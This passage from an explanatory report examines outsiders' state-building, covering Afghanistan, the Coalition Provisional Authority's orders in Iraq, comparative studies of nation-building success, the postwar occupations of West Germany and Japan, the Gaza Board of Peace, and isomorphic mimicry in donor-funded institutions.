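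There is a better argument that the outcome could have been different if the United States had used the first few years well. Malkasian describes the period up to about 2005 as deceptively peaceful, when only a tenth of the war's American military deaths occurred. Swenson points out that Afghanistan had been calm for decades before the communist coup of 1978, under a limited state that worked with religious and tribal leaders. He thinks the United States could have acted quickly while the country was quiet, kept its distance from warlords, insisted on honest elections and stopped paying for institutions that refused to reform. Instead, it left the courts to Italy, which did little until 2003 and achieved little after that.

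A 2007 United Nations report to which Wardak contributed made a detailed proposal for the courts. Councils would handle civil cases and minor crimes, while state courts would keep serious crimes and hear appeals. New human rights units would check both for abuses. Outsiders could design a sensible way to combine the elders' local standing with the state's powers, but they still needed the consent of people who stood to lose by it. Afghan judges and justice officials reacted angrily to the proposal, and a later bill to regulate the councils failed after the women's ministry and the human rights commission objected that it would lend respectability to bodies that mistreated women.

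Many writers still emphasize American decisions. The Dispatch's *The 20 Years' War* lists blunders by all four presidents, from George W. Bush's small force and his invasion of Iraq to Biden's withdrawal. Atlantic Council's *The six strategic mistakes that led to US defeat in Afghanistan* (2026) also attributes the defeat more to choices than to fate. Others doubt that more attention would have helped. Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network told SIGAR that Afghans may have been lucky that Iraq distracted the Americans, because American efforts in Afghanistan were already unhelpful.

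Both sides could be right about different things. More troops and money for the same courts, commanders and ministers would probably have achieved little, since the large increases after 2009 achieved little. But nobody tried the different project of a settlement with the defeated Taliban and a less centralised constitution. The Afghanistan War Commission (2026), which Congress set up to study the whole war, had interviewed 307 people by the end of July but had published no findings. Its final report is due in August 2027.

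### Taliban rule since 2021

The Taliban still govern Afghanistan in 2026. Russia recognised their government in 2025, but most countries have not. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Taliban Rule in Afghanistan* describes them strengthening their control by forcibly resettling Pashtuns in the north and centre of the country, at the expense of other groups. By 2024 their only consistent armed opponent was the Islamic State, which is even more extreme.

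The Taliban took over the state's courts and appointed their own judges, who apply the group's interpretation of Islamic law. They also dismissed the female judges, who had made up about a tenth of the judiciary in 2013. When Taliban judges competed with the republic's courts, a farmer who walked past a government courthouse to reach a Taliban judge gave some evidence of what he preferred. He now has far fewer alternatives, so a busy Taliban court is no longer a sign that people trust it.

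## What became of the laws and offices imposed on Iraq?

Iraq had many of the institutions that Afghanistan lacked. When American and British forces invaded in March 2003, it had ministries with payrolls, a large army, trained judges and a civil code its lawyers knew well. The Baath Party, led by Saddam Hussein since 1979, had ruled through these institutions for 35 years. The Americans meant to remove the people at the top and keep the rest running, much as they had governed Japan through its existing ministries after 1945. *Hard Lessons* (2009), a history by the Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction (SIGIR), reports that the strategy President Bush approved ten days before the invasion assumed the ministries would survive.

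Most officials left their offices during the invasion, and looters then stripped the buildings. Paul Bremer arrived on 12 May to lead the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA), the occupation government. He was a former American diplomat who had never served in the Middle East and spoke no Arabic. On 16 May he gave the CPA full executive, legislative and judicial power. It lasted 14 months and issued 100 numbered orders. The first two removed much of the old state, and many of the others tried to introduce new laws and offices.

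### Purging the civil service

Order 1 barred anyone in the top four ranks of the Baath Party from public employment. It also dismissed full members of any rank who worked in the top three layers of management in a ministry, university, hospital or state company. American intelligence had estimated that the top four ranks contained about 20,000 people, or one percent of the party. RAND's *Occupying Iraq* (2009), a history of the CPA, puts the number of senior members purged at about 30,000.

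These people were few in a country of about 25 million, but they included many who knew how to run a ministry or a hospital. Jay Garner, whom Bremer had replaced, and the CIA's Baghdad station chief urged Bremer to soften the order. He answered that he had his instructions from Washington. Ricardo Sanchez, who commanded the coalition's troops, later said that the order had eliminated the country's entire government and civic capacity.

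Sanchez was exaggerating. Finance ministry officials had saved their payroll records when the war began, and the CPA used them to pay salaries and pensions within weeks. Looting and staff absences had also crippled many offices before Bremer signed the order, so nobody can say how much of the damage it caused. But the order did keep experienced managers from coming back to repair that damage.

The order had many supporters in Iraq. Saddam's government had persecuted Kurds and Shia Muslims, who together made up most of the population, and many of them feared that the Baathists would return to power. Most Iraqis agreed that some kind of purge was necessary, but critics objected that many members had joined the party only to get by. In *Lessons of De-Baathification in Iraq* (2013), ICTJ, an organisation that studies how countries deal with past abuses, blames the purge for the collapse of many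 state functions. It recommends vetting instead, which would have considered each person's conduct as well as their rank.

Order 1 outlived the CPA because powerful Iraqis found it useful. Bremer soon handed the purge to Iraqi politicians, and Ahmed Chalabi, a Shia who had returned from exile, became the first chairman of the commission in charge. Sunni Arabs, the minority that had dominated Saddam's government, increasingly saw the purge as an attack on them. According to the Middle East Institute, each side's fears heightened the other's. Large numbers of Sunnis joined the insurgency, and their violence made Shia parties even less willing to relax the rules. In 2008 parliament replaced Bremer's order with its own law on the same subject, and before the 2010 election officials used the process to bar about 500 candidates.

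### Dissolving the army

A week after the purge began, Order 2 abolished the defence ministry, the armed forces and the intelligence services. Some 500,000 men lost their jobs. About 300,000 were conscripts, who could claim a small final payment, but officers ranked colonel or above got no payment or pension.

Within days, former soldiers were demonstrating outside American bases. In Mosul, Iraqi police shot a protester dead, and 18 American soldiers were wounded in the riots that followed. Bremer then agreed to pay salaries and pensions to members of the old army. David Petraeus, the American general in charge of Mosul, later said that the order had created "tens of thousands, if not hundreds of thousands" of additional enemies.

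Walter Slocombe, the CPA official who drafted the order, replied that there was no army left to dissolve. RAND agrees that the soldiers had deserted en masse. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, added that the old army was corrupt, badly organised and a tool of oppression, and Kurdish and Shia leaders opposed reviving it. But some American commanders, whose leaflets had urged Iraqi soldiers not to fight, believed the men had gone home to wait for instructions. American brigade commanders across the country had already begun to re-form units through Iraqi officers.

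Nobody disputes that the barracks were empty. But an institution can exist while nobody is carrying out its roles, as the British monarchy does when the royal family is asleep. The Iraqi army still existed in that sense if its soldiers would have returned when called, expecting their comrades to return too and expecting to be paid. Conscripts probably had little reason to return. Career officers had more, and the order took away the most senior officers' pensions. Nobody attempted a nationwide recall, so it is impossible to know how many would have returned.

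The CPA planned to replace the old army with about 40,000 volunteers, trained over two and a half years. The first division would not be ready until autumn 2004, which left Iraq with hardly any army of its own while the insurgency grew. The insurgency had other causes, including the occupation itself, and Petraeus's estimate is a judgment nobody could check. But the Americans later acted as if employment mattered. According to SIGIR's *Learning From Iraq* (2013), they spent about $370 million to employ roughly 100,000 fighters, most of them Sunni insurgents, under the Sons of Iraq programme.

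It is still unclear who made the decision. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the inspector general that he first heard of it the day before Bremer signed the order. RAND reports that officials had briefed the president and his main advisers on both orders and that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had approved them. *US Blunders in Iraq* (2010), a journal article, concludes that Vice President Dick Cheney was the most likely decision maker.

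### A hundred orders in fourteen months

Many of the later orders were meant to open up a state-run economy. Under Saddam, only Iraqis and resident citizens of other Arab countries could own shares in an Iraqi company, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Overview of Commercial Law in Pre-War Iraq* (2003). Order 39 let foreigners own an entire Iraqi business, though not land. The U.S. government's *Overview of CPA Orders Affecting Iraqi Commercial Law* (2004) lists many other changes, including an income tax of 15 percent, twenty-year patents, a new stock exchange, and laws on bankruptcy, banking and the central bank. Other orders dealt with elections, the media and traffic.

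The CPA's right to make such changes was doubtful. The Hague Convention of 1907 requires an occupying power to respect the laws already in force. The CPA relied instead on a resolution in which the United Nations asked it to create conditions in which Iraqis could choose their own political future. Just before the CPA dissolved, the political scientist Nathan Brown wrote in *The Fate of CPA Orders in Iraq after June 30* that the CPA had read its powers expansively and sometimes implausibly.

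It also kept Iraqis out of lawmaking. Brown notes that officials drafted nearly all the orders in secret and in English, and translated them into Arabic only after they had taken effect. Haider Ala Hamoudi, an American law professor of Iraqi descent who has advised the Iraqi government, writes in *Legal Change and Iraq*, a 2008 blog post on Opinio Juris, that Iraqi officials had one day to comment on a draft. He adds that some of the translations used the wrong legal terms, but because the English text was authoritative, an Iraqi judge who could barely read English was supposed to follow it over the Arabic.

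The drafters seldom knew Iraqi law. Hamoudi recalls one who dismissed the idea of a single theory covering both contracts and liability for damage as "medieval." That idea is standard in French and German law, and the Iraqi code is built on it. Few of the CPA's staff stayed long enough to learn. Many signed up for three months, and only seven people served for the CPA's entire existence.

Bremer expected his laws to last. In his final order, on 28 June 2004, the Coalition Provisional Authority (2004) transferred his powers to the Iraqi prime minister and kept everything it had issued in force until Iraqi legislation changed it.

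### Which orders took effect?

Iraqi lawyers generally accept that the CPA's orders are valid unless repealed, Hamoudi reports in *Reconsidering the 'Rule of Law' in Iraq*. The CPA took care to publish them in the Official Gazette, the normal last step in making an Iraqi law, and put the issues online. Yet few of the orders changed what people did, and most lawyers and judges hardly knew what they contained. Hamoudi concludes that the CPA confused making valid law with getting people to act on it, and that correct procedure can achieve only the first.

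American officials tended to blame Iraqis for not respecting the rule of law, and to prescribe training. Hamoudi thinks this explanation is nearly as naive as the original mistake, because Iraqis obey some laws and not others, like everyone else. In Iraqi Kurdistan, almost all drivers had begun wearing seat belts after the law required it, while smokers ignored a smoking ban. Road deaths were alarmingly common, and there was already a public campaign against speeding. Hardly anyone worried about cigarettes, and legislators had passed the ban mainly to show that they accepted international standards.

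Even while it governed, the CPA could not always get ministries to follow its rules. A ministry was allowed to award its own contracts only after Bremer had certified its procedures. He certified two ministries, but others kept signing contracts anyway. The table shows what happened to several of the CPA's main measures.

| CPA measure | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Purge of Baath Party members (Order 1) | Iraqi politicians enforced it, and parliament replaced it with its own law in 2008 |
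| Suspension of the death penalty (Order 7) | The interim Iraqi government restored the penalty in August 2004 |
| Foreign investment (Order 39) | Parliament replaced it with an investment law in 2006 |
| Central bank and stock exchange (Orders 56 and 74) | Both institutions were still operating under them twenty years later |
| Changes to criminal procedure | Most of the criminal judges Hamoudi knew could not make sense of them and paid almost no attention |
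| A commission with sole power over certain property claims | At least one court, in Tikrit, went on hearing the claims because its judges had not heard of the change |

Dan Stigall, an American lawyer, described the Tikrit case in a comment on Hamoudi's post. He had to give the news to a judge, who was astonished.

Brown predicted, largely correctly, that Iraqi governments would replace the orders piece by piece rather than all at once, since new regimes in the Arab world had nearly always kept the laws they inherited. He also noticed that the courts, the electoral commission and the central bank had already begun to work under CPA orders by June 2004. The orders seem to have taken hold best where they gave an organisation its own staff and tasks, or where influential Iraqis wanted them. They did worst where they required judges to replace a familiar procedure with an unfamiliar one.

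This pattern is based on a handful of orders. Hamoudi also wrote from experience, only about four years after the occupation government ended, and he said that the judges' treatment of the criminal procedure changes deserved a proper study.

### The borrowed code that lasted

The Civil Code of 1951, the law Iraqi lawyers most revere, is largely foreign, which suggests that Iraqis do not reject foreign law as such. It governs contracts, debts and compensation for damage, though not marriage or inheritance. Its main author was Abd al-Razzaq al-Sanhuri, an Egyptian jurist, and most of its European material came from France.

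Sanhuri began work on the code in the 1930s, while he was dean of the Baghdad law school at the Iraqi government's invitation. A committee finished it in 1946 after about a decade of work. Parliament passed it in 1951, and it took effect in 1953. By then lawyers, legislators and others had debated it at length, so they knew what to expect. Sanhuri wrote in Arabic and tried to show that each borrowed rule was compatible with classical Islamic law. The codes of several other Arab countries, including Syria, Libya and Kuwait, draw on his similar work for Egypt.

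Hamoudi doubts that Islamic texts led Sanhuri to his conclusions. He thinks Sanhuri wanted a modern code, started from the French one and then looked for support in the texts, sometimes misusing them. But this effort made the code much less controversial. Hamoudi compares Iraqi lawyers' feeling for the code to Americans' reverence for their constitution. When he was writing, Kurdistan had governed itself for nearly two decades, but its judges could still discuss a case easily with judges from Baghdad because they had all learned the same articles. By then the code had survived the fall of the monarchy, several coups, Saddam and the American occupation.

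Hamoudi attributes the difference to how the two sets of laws were made, which fits the statistical finding that adapted law tends to work better. But the comparison is not entirely fair to the CPA. Unlike the CPA, Sanhuri was not working during an insurgency. His code had been in force for more than fifty years when Hamoudi praised it, and Hamoudi does not say how well provincial judges knew it in 1958. The code also deals mostly with private law, which lawyers can change among themselves more easily than the rules about who holds power.

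People may still reject an imposed law that resembles their own, though. Stigall gives the example of Louisiana, where Spain imposed its law on colonists used to French law. The two systems were similar, yet to some extent the colonists settled their disputes out of court by French rules. The CPA asked for a bigger change from Iraqis, who already had a code they trusted.

### What did the money buy?

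The United States spent about $60 billion on rebuilding Iraq and wasted at least $8 billion of it, according to SIGIR's final audit. ABC News' *US May Have Wasted $8 Billion in Effort to Rebuild Iraq* (2013) reports that the State Department called the estimate "premature" because poor records made it impossible to measure the waste precisely. The poor records are a good reason to doubt the estimate, but they don't show that it is too high. The CPA also spent about $20 billion of Iraq's own money, much of it from oil.

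Some projects failed because nobody could run them. Alpher (2013), in *Learning from SIGIR's Final Report on Iraq Reconstruction*, mentions an American-built health centre that stood unused because nobody had trained the staff to operate the equipment. In 2009 the special inspector general for Iraq reconstruction (SIGIR) judged that reconstruction had generally missed its goals for infrastructure, including electricity and oil, but had generally met its goals for the army and police, which eventually received more than $25 billion.

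The army did not live up to that judgment. In June 2014 fighters from the Islamic State captured Mosul, Iraq's second city, from a much larger government force that mostly fled. Equipment and training made little difference once soldiers expected their commanders and comrades to run, as in Afghanistan seven years later. But the Iraqi state survived, unlike the Afghan republic. Its forces retook Mosul in 2017 with American air support and the help of Shia militias, many of them backed by Iran. By then parliament had made the militias part of the official armed forces.

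### Sharing out the government

Iraqi voters approved a permanent constitution in October 2005. It created a federal state in which parliament chooses the prime minister. Most Sunni Arabs opposed it. More than two-thirds of voters rejected it in two provinces, and the same result in one more province would have blocked it.

Iraqi politicians follow the custom of dividing offices by community more faithfully than any rule in the constitution. The president is a Kurd, the prime minister a Shia Arab and the speaker of parliament a Sunni Arab, and the parties divide the ministries in a similar way. Iraqis call this *muhasasa*, or apportionment. The CPA helped establish it by choosing its Iraqi advisory council largely according to community. Politicians have followed the written deadlines for forming a government much less closely. They missed them after the first election under the constitution,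 and after the 2021 election they took a year to agree on a cabinet.

The custom gives each large community a reason to stay in the system, which may help explain why the state has held together. It also gives party leaders ministries to use for patronage and leaves few parties in opposition to hold them to account. In 2019 huge crowds demanded an end to it. Security forces and militias killed hundreds of protesters and the prime minister resigned, but the custom survived.

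Iraq still holds elections, and they matter. About 12 million people voted in November 2025, or 56 percent of those registered. Some 9 million eligible Iraqis had not registered, so turnout among all eligible adults was closer to 40 percent. Prime Minister Mohammed Shia al-Sudani's coalition won the most seats, 46 of 329, but he lost his post because an alliance of Shia parties together held more seats and settled on Ali al-Zaidi as prime minister, who belonged to none of them.

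Al-Zaidi took office on 14 May 2026 with only 14 ministers, according to Xinhua's *Iraqi parliament approves 3 deputy PMs, 11 ministers after 5-month standoff* (2026). The parties took another five months to agree on most of the rest, including the ministers of defence and the interior. Reuters' *Iraq parliament approves remaining cabinet posts, PM deputies* (2026) reports that the parties were still arguing over the ministry for displaced people. Aldroubi's *Iraqi parliament approves key cabinet posts, including US-sanctioned deputy PM* (2026) notes that the new interior minister is the son-in-law of former prime minister Nouri al-Maliki.

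Iraq's politicians therefore accept that elections decide how strong each party is when the bargaining starts. Afghanistan's leaders did not accept even that in 2020, when two men held presidential inaugurations on the same day. But armed groups also take part in Iraq's bargaining. One of the new deputy prime ministers, Laith al-Khazali, is a leader of Asaib Ahl al-Haq, an Iran-backed militia that the United States lists as a terrorist organisation. According to *Iraq parliament fills Cabinet posts, naming a US-sanctioned deputy prime minister* (Abdul-Zahra, 2026), American forces arrested al-Khazali in 2007 over an attack that killed five of their soldiers, and released him two years later.

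## How often has state-building by outsiders worked?

Outsiders have tried to set up or repair governments in many countries besides Afghanistan and Iraq. Several research teams have counted how many of these attempts succeeded. Their estimates range from about a quarter to four-fifths, mostly because they study different countries and define success differently.

### From a quarter to four-fifths

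In *Lessons from the Past*, Minxin Pei and Sara Kasper (2003) identified 16 American attempts to build democracies among more than 200 US military interventions abroad. In each one, the United States overthrew a government or kept one from falling, sent large numbers of ground troops, and took part in running the country. An attempt counted as a success if, ten years after the troops left, the country scored above 3 on Polity, an index that runs from −10 to 10. This is a lenient test, since many researchers who use the index require at least 6. Pei and Kasper set Afghanistan aside because the troops had only just arrived, and of the other 15 attempts, only those in West Germany, Japan, Grenada and Panama succeeded.

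Ten years is an arbitrary cut-off. The Dominican Republic counts as a failure, but its president lost an election and handed over power in 1978, twelve years after American troops left.

A team led by the former American envoy James Dobbins studied a different list of countries in *America's Role in Nation-Building* (Dobbins, McGinn and colleagues, 2003): Germany, Japan, Somalia, Haiti, Bosnia, Kosovo and Afghanistan. The team defined success as an enduring transfer of democratic institutions, which is close to Pei and Kasper's test, but the two lists have only four countries in common. Dobbins's team left out Vietnam, the Dominican Republic, Grenada and Panama as shorter or more limited efforts, which removed two of Pei and Kasper's four successes and some of their failures.

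The team's later studies for RAND added peace as a separate test. *The UN's Role in Nation-Building* (2005) compared eight operations led by the United Nations with eight led by the United States, including Iraq. *Overcoming Obstacles to Peace* (2013) covered 20 operations since the Cold War and counted a country as peaceful if fighting killed fewer than about 1,000 people a year. Jones, Wilson and colleagues (2005), in *What Have We Learned About Establishing Internal Security in Nation-Building?*, used the stricter test of whether the outsiders had established security inside the country.

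| Study | Test | Countries that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Pei and Kasper | Democratic three years after American troops left | 5 of 15 |
| Pei and Kasper | Democratic ten years after American troops left | 4 of 15 |
| RAND (2005) | Democratic in 2004 | 10 of 16 |
| RAND (2005) | At peace in 2004 | 11 of 16 |
| RAND (2013) | At peace in 2012 | 16 of 20 |
| Jones and colleagues | Internal security established | 2 of 9 |

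The results also depend on the year in which researchers check. The Congo counts as a failure in the 2005 study because it was at war in 2004, although the UN operation there had ended forty years earlier and no large-scale fighting had followed for more than a decade. The same study called East Timor an ideal showcase for the UN, but conflict broke out soon after the peacekeepers left, and foreign troops had to return. Sudan passed in 2012 but was back in civil war by 2023.

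### Peace without better government

Good government was much harder to achieve than peace. On a ten-point scale, the 20 countries in RAND's 2013 study gained an average of 2.15 points for political freedom in the first ten years, but only 0.61 for government effectiveness, which fell in three of them.

RAND's explanation is that patronage networks, in which leaders hand out jobs and money in return for support, often accept a peace deal that gives them a share of power. They seldom accept an honest tax office or an independent court, because these would cut off the money. Outsiders made such deals with very different networks, based on tribe in Sierra Leone and social class in El Salvador, and got similar results.

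Even the effectiveness scores need careful interpretation. Afghanistan had one of the largest gains, 1.53 points, but its government collapsed eight years after the study came out. The index apparently didn't measure whether the government could survive without its foreign backers.

The troops, money and time that outsiders committed explain less of the outcome than one might expect. Dobbins and his colleagues thought all three mattered, and they blamed thin forces for much of the trouble in Afghanistan, which had fewer than one foreign soldier for every thousand people in 2004. But Iraq had about seven per thousand at the peak, more than the five or so in occupied Japan. The largest UN mission in the 2005 study was smaller than the smallest American one, yet seven of the eight countries with UN missions were at peace, compared with four of the eight with American missions. The study also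 found that security without aid was much more likely to produce economic growth than aid without security.

Consent made a far bigger difference. In 17 of the 20 operations since the Cold War, the warring parties had agreed to let the outsiders in, and 16 of those countries, all but the Democratic Republic of the Congo, were at peace in 2012. The outsiders had no agreement in Somalia, Afghanistan or Iraq, and none of the three was at peace.

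### Do outsiders choose the hardest places?

Outsiders usually attempt state-building in countries whose governments have already broken down, so success rates can make their efforts look less effective than they are. Similarly, hospitals have higher death rates than hotels because sick people go to hospitals.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 100 countries have just come out of civil war. Half are fragile and each have a 20 percent chance of staying at peace on their own, and the other half each have an 80 percent chance. Outsiders go to 40 of the fragile countries, where they raise the chance of peace to 40 percent, and to 10 of the others, where they raise it to 90 percent.

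Help improves the odds of peace in every country that receives it. On average, 25 of the 50 countries that receive help will stay at peace, and only 16 of them would have done so without it. The help still looks harmful, because 34 of the 50 countries that receive none will stay at peace.

A fair test therefore needs to compare countries in similar trouble. Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis (2000), in *International Peacebuilding*, made an early attempt with data on 124 civil wars since 1945. They argue that the chance of peace depends on how hostile the two sides are, how much capacity the country has left, and how much help it gets from abroad, and that more capacity or more help can partly make up for a lack of the other. After allowing for such differences, they found that UN operations improved the odds of peace. The evidence was strongest for missions that combined peacekeeping with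 civilian work such as economic reconstruction and supervising elections. Doyle (2007), in *The John W. Holmes Lecture*, describes their later book, which extends the data to 129 wars and adds detailed case studies.

Virginia Page Fortna (2004) notes that the earlier study measured success only two years after each war ended, a test East Timor would have passed. She instead studied how long peace lasted. After adjusting for where peacekeepers tend to go, she also found that they helped.

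Peacekeepers usually arrive after the two sides have signed an agreement, often because both are exhausted, and this advantage is hard to adjust for. When Dobbins's team presented its 2005 study, a speaker gave the choice of cases as one reason for the UN's better record (transcript in Brookings 2012). The study adds that the American cases were harder and that the UN kept its experienced staff, while the United States tended to staff each operation as if it were the first.

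The evidence on overthrowing governments is much less encouraging. In *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten examined 70 twentieth-century cases in which foreigners removed a government. On average, these countries became hardly more democratic. Elections and other democratic reforms were not enough unless the country was already fairly rich, had few deep social divisions and had some experience of representative government.

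Downes also writes, in *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, that more than 40 percent of countries where foreigners imposed a regime change had a civil war within ten years. Some would have had one anyway, because foreigners often overthrow governments that are already in trouble. But Downes (2023) studies two centuries of cases in *Catastrophic Success* and concludes that regime change itself makes civil war more likely. Helping two tired armies keep an agreement is very different from replacing a government by force, so a single success rate for both is of little use in planning either.

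### West Germany and Japan after 1945

West Germany and Japan are the standard examples of success. Both became stable, prosperous democracies within about a decade. Dobbins (2003) concluded that they showed democracy could be transferred, and that no later effort had matched them. But in both countries the occupiers built largely on what was already there.

In Japan the Americans governed through the existing cabinet and ministries. They kept Emperor Hirohito on the throne, and his order to surrender had already persuaded millions of armed men to stop fighting. According to Pei and Kasper, the Americans investigated 2.5 million people but removed only about 40,000 politicians, officials and businessmen. They also barred a much larger number of military officers from public life. Many of those purged soon returned to public life. In the first election after the occupation, people who had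 lost their political rights in the purge made up 42 percent of the winners.

The Americans changed a great deal at the top. They abolished the army and navy, gave women the vote, and broke up the family holding companies that controlled much of industry, though most of the firms under them kept operating. Their staff drafted a new constitution in about a week in February 1946. It reduced the emperor to a symbol and let the courts strike down laws. Nobody amended it in the next 75 years. Under a land reform, the government bought out landlords and sold the fields to their tenants, which gave millions of farmers a reason to support the new order.

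Germany's central government had disappeared by the time the Allies took over, so the Allies ruled directly and revived town and state governments first. They dissolved the Nazi Party, repealed its main laws and closed its special courts. The ordinary courts soon reopened and applied the civil code of 1900. The Allies left most civil servants and business leaders in place, and many of the former Nazis they did dismiss came back as the Cold War began. Germans wrote the constitution of 1949 themselves, within limits the Allies had set. Konrad Adenauer, who presided over the drafting and became the first chancellor, had been mayor of Cologne until the Nazis removed him in 1933.

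The occupiers mostly captured existing institutions. They changed who gave the orders and what the orders could be, but let the tax offices and district courts keep operating. In Cuba and Haiti, by contrast, Americans had to manage the treasury and put down revolts themselves, which made them look like colonial rulers.

### Why did these two succeed?

Prior state capacity is the most convincing explanation for how quickly normal government resumed. It doesn't explain why the governments became democratic, since the same officials had recently served dictators and generals. Earlier experience of constitutional rule may help explain that. Germany had been a democracy from 1919 to 1933, and parties had governed Japan for much of the 1920s. Pei and Kasper found no such experience in any of the countries where American efforts failed.

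Wealth, measured by income, is a weaker explanation. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Japan's income per head in 1950 was only about a fifth of America's. But both countries had educated workers and engineers who knew how to run modern industry, so they could use aid well.

Total defeat discredited the old leaders and left no rival army. It also helped that someone had the authority to surrender. Saddam Hussein's government lost completely in 2003 too, but nobody surrendered on its behalf, and part of its former army joined the insurgency.

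The Soviet threat gave Americans a reason to stay in Germany and Japan, and gave Germans and Japanese a reason to want them there. But South Vietnam also faced a communist enemy, and American support did not save it. The length of the occupation explains even less. Germany and Japan were each occupied for about seven years, while American forces spent almost twenty years in Haiti and, by Pei and Kasper's count, 33 in Panama without establishing a democracy in either.

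East Germany had the same laws, the same kind of officials, a similar economy and the same defeat as West Germany, but the Soviet Union occupied it and it became a dictatorship. Favourable local conditions were therefore not enough, and the occupiers' aims mattered a great deal. But when the United States tried to bring democracy to much poorer countries with weaker states, it mostly failed. West Germany and Japan seem to have needed both a capable state and an occupier that wanted democracy, though two cases cannot show how much each of their other advantages added.

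### Whose government is it?

The political scientist David Lake describes a further difficulty in *The Statebuilder's Dilemma* (2016). Rebuilding a state is expensive, and a country willing to pay for it usually wants something in return, such as military bases or help against an enemy. It therefore supports local leaders who will provide these things. But if the population wants something else, those leaders lose legitimacy at home by being loyal to their sponsor. The problem may get worse the more the sponsor cares about the result.

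Pei and Kasper's record fits this argument. They count seven governments that depended almost entirely on Washington, including those of South Vietnam and of Cambodia in the early 1970s. None became a democracy within ten years of the Americans leaving. Pei and Kasper suggest these governments lacked local legitimacy and had to rely on repression once the Americans had gone. The weakest governments may also have needed the most support, so dependence could be a result of weakness as well as a cause of it.

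In West Germany the dilemma hardly arose. Adenauer was so close to the occupying powers that in 1949 the opposition leader, Kurt Schumacher, insulted him as "chancellor of the Allies". But most West Germans feared the Soviet Union and wanted American protection, so Adenauer could please Washington and his own voters with the same policies. He won the next two elections, and in 1957 his party and its Bavarian ally took more than half the vote.

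Nicaragua was less fortunate. In 1912 President Adolfo Díaz asked for American marines to put down a revolt, and his government then gave the United States exclusive rights to build a canal. A small force of marines stayed for most of the next two decades, largely because governments friendly to Washington could not count on surviving without them. So far this is what Lake would predict.

His argument explains the end of the occupation less well. American officials supervised the elections of 1928 and 1932, and the Liberals, who had fought the government Washington supported, won both. By then the United States no longer insisted on keeping its old allies in power. But it had also created a National Guard that was stronger than any other institution in the country. The marines left in January 1933. Three years later the Guard's commander, Anastasio Somoza, forced out the president, who had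 been legitimately elected but whose army expected to obey Somoza instead. Somoza's family held power until 1979.

The UN can partly avoid Lake's dilemma because it has little use for a loyal client. For much the same reason, its members are rarely willing to pay for large missions. In 2005 the United States was spending about $4.5 billion a month on military operations in Iraq, more than the UN spent in a year on all 17 of its peacekeeping missions.

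### Bosnia, Kosovo and Gaza

Some international administrations last much longer than their founders intended. In Bosnia, a foreign High Representative could still impose laws in 2025, thirty years after the war ended. That year a Bosnian court upheld the conviction of Milorad Dodik, president of the Serb part of the country, for defying the High Representative's decisions, and he lost his post. The UN mission that took charge of Kosovo in 1999 was still there in 2025, although it had largely stopped governing after Kosovo declared independence in 2008.

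The newest attempt is in Gaza. On 17 November 2025, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2803* (2025) endorsed President Trump's plan to end the war between Israel and Hamas, the Islamist movement that had ruled the territory since 2007. Security Council Report's *S/RES/2803* (2025) records 13 votes in favour, with China and Russia abstaining.

The plan gives overall authority to a Board of Peace, which Trump chairs. A committee of Palestinian experts without party ties is supposed to run public services under the Board's supervision, and an international force is supposed to help disarm Hamas, protect civilians and train a new police force. Hamas is barred from the government. The Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, can take over once it completes a programme of reforms. The Board depends on voluntary contributions, and its mandate runs until the end of 2027.

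A year later the committee had still not entered Gaza. Mroue (2026) reported in *A high-stakes test for Trump's Gaza ceasefire board as Hamas disarmament looms* an agreement in July on disarmament, Israeli withdrawal and the transfer to civilian rule, but by the end of November Hamas had not given up its weapons. Israel approved a first, limited deployment of the international force on 29 November. According to AsiaOne's *Board of Peace officials brief Trump and UN on Gaza developments* (2026), the troops will come from Morocco and Uganda, and Israel says no reconstruction can begin until Hamas disarms. Malvisi (2026) notes in *Who will really govern Gaza as Israel clears limited multinational force?* that Israel has not said when the troops will arrive and describes their task much more narrowly than the UN does.

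The Board is also asking Israel to let police recruits travel to Egypt for training and return, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Board of Peace issues Israel a list of demands for Gaza*. *Gaza's shadow government draws up plans for emergency relief* (Mohanna, 2026) describes the excluded committee as "cautiously optimistic".

Both sides have accepted the plan on paper, which in RAND's study was the best sign of success. But neither has yet agreed to a step that requires it to give something up. Israel has not let the committee into Gaza, and Hamas has not disarmed. If the committee starts work, it will answer to a Board led by Israel's closest ally, and it will have to persuade people in Gaza that it is their government.

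## Can outsiders change how institutions work, or only how they look?

After violent unrest in Solomon Islands in the early 2000s, a large international mission came to restore security and justice. Its showpieces were a modern courthouse and jail that cost millions of dollars. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) reports that the courthouse opened only twice in its first year and the jail held a handful of inmates. Magistrates rarely visited, and a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

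The three development researchers call this isomorphic mimicry, which means adopting the outward form of a working institution without its function. They think foreign donors unintentionally encourage it.

### Why organisations copy each other

The idea comes from a 1983 sociology paper, *The Iron Cage Revisited*, in which Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become similar even when this does not make them more efficient. They described three processes. An organisation may copy because somebody it depends on requires it, as when a charity adopts its funder's accounting rules. It may copy a successful rival because it is unsure what works, as American firms did with quality circles. Or organisations may become similar because their professional staff learned the same methods at similar universities. DiMaggio and Powell expected more copying where organisations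 depend heavily on others for money and have vague goals. Both are often true of justice ministries in poor countries.

Pritchett and colleagues add that such a ministry can defend itself by pointing either to what it has achieved or to its resemblance to ministries that work elsewhere. Achievements take years and are hard to measure, but a ministry can pass a model law or hold a training course before the next grant is due. Donors also find it easier to report courses and laws than better justice. Sometimes the resemblance conceals fraud, as when Afghan payrolls listed police who didn't exist, but the pattern can continue even if everyone is honest.

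Donors can respond to a failed project with a better policy, more training or more money. These are all sensible ideas, but they may leave the organisation as it was. Donors can also set up a separate project with its own staff. That often succeeds, but it may need so much money and skill that the government cannot repeat it across the country.

Pritchett and colleagues object to copying courts, schools and ministries, where results depend on the judgment of thousands of people dealing with the public. They think a cheap vaccine should go everywhere, and they accept copying ways to stop hyperinflation because there are only so many. But successful countries organise courts, schools and ministries differently from one another. The Dutch government, for example, pays for pupils to attend schools of their choice instead of running one large school system, and Dutch pupils do about as well as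 those in other rich countries.

### Better budgets on paper

Mozambique reformed its public finances after its civil war, with new laws and an advanced computer system. By donors' criteria, only South Africa and Mauritius had better public finance systems in Africa. But when Andrews and others separated the indicators, Mozambique averaged a B for its laws and procedures and a C for what officials did with them. Officials complained that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

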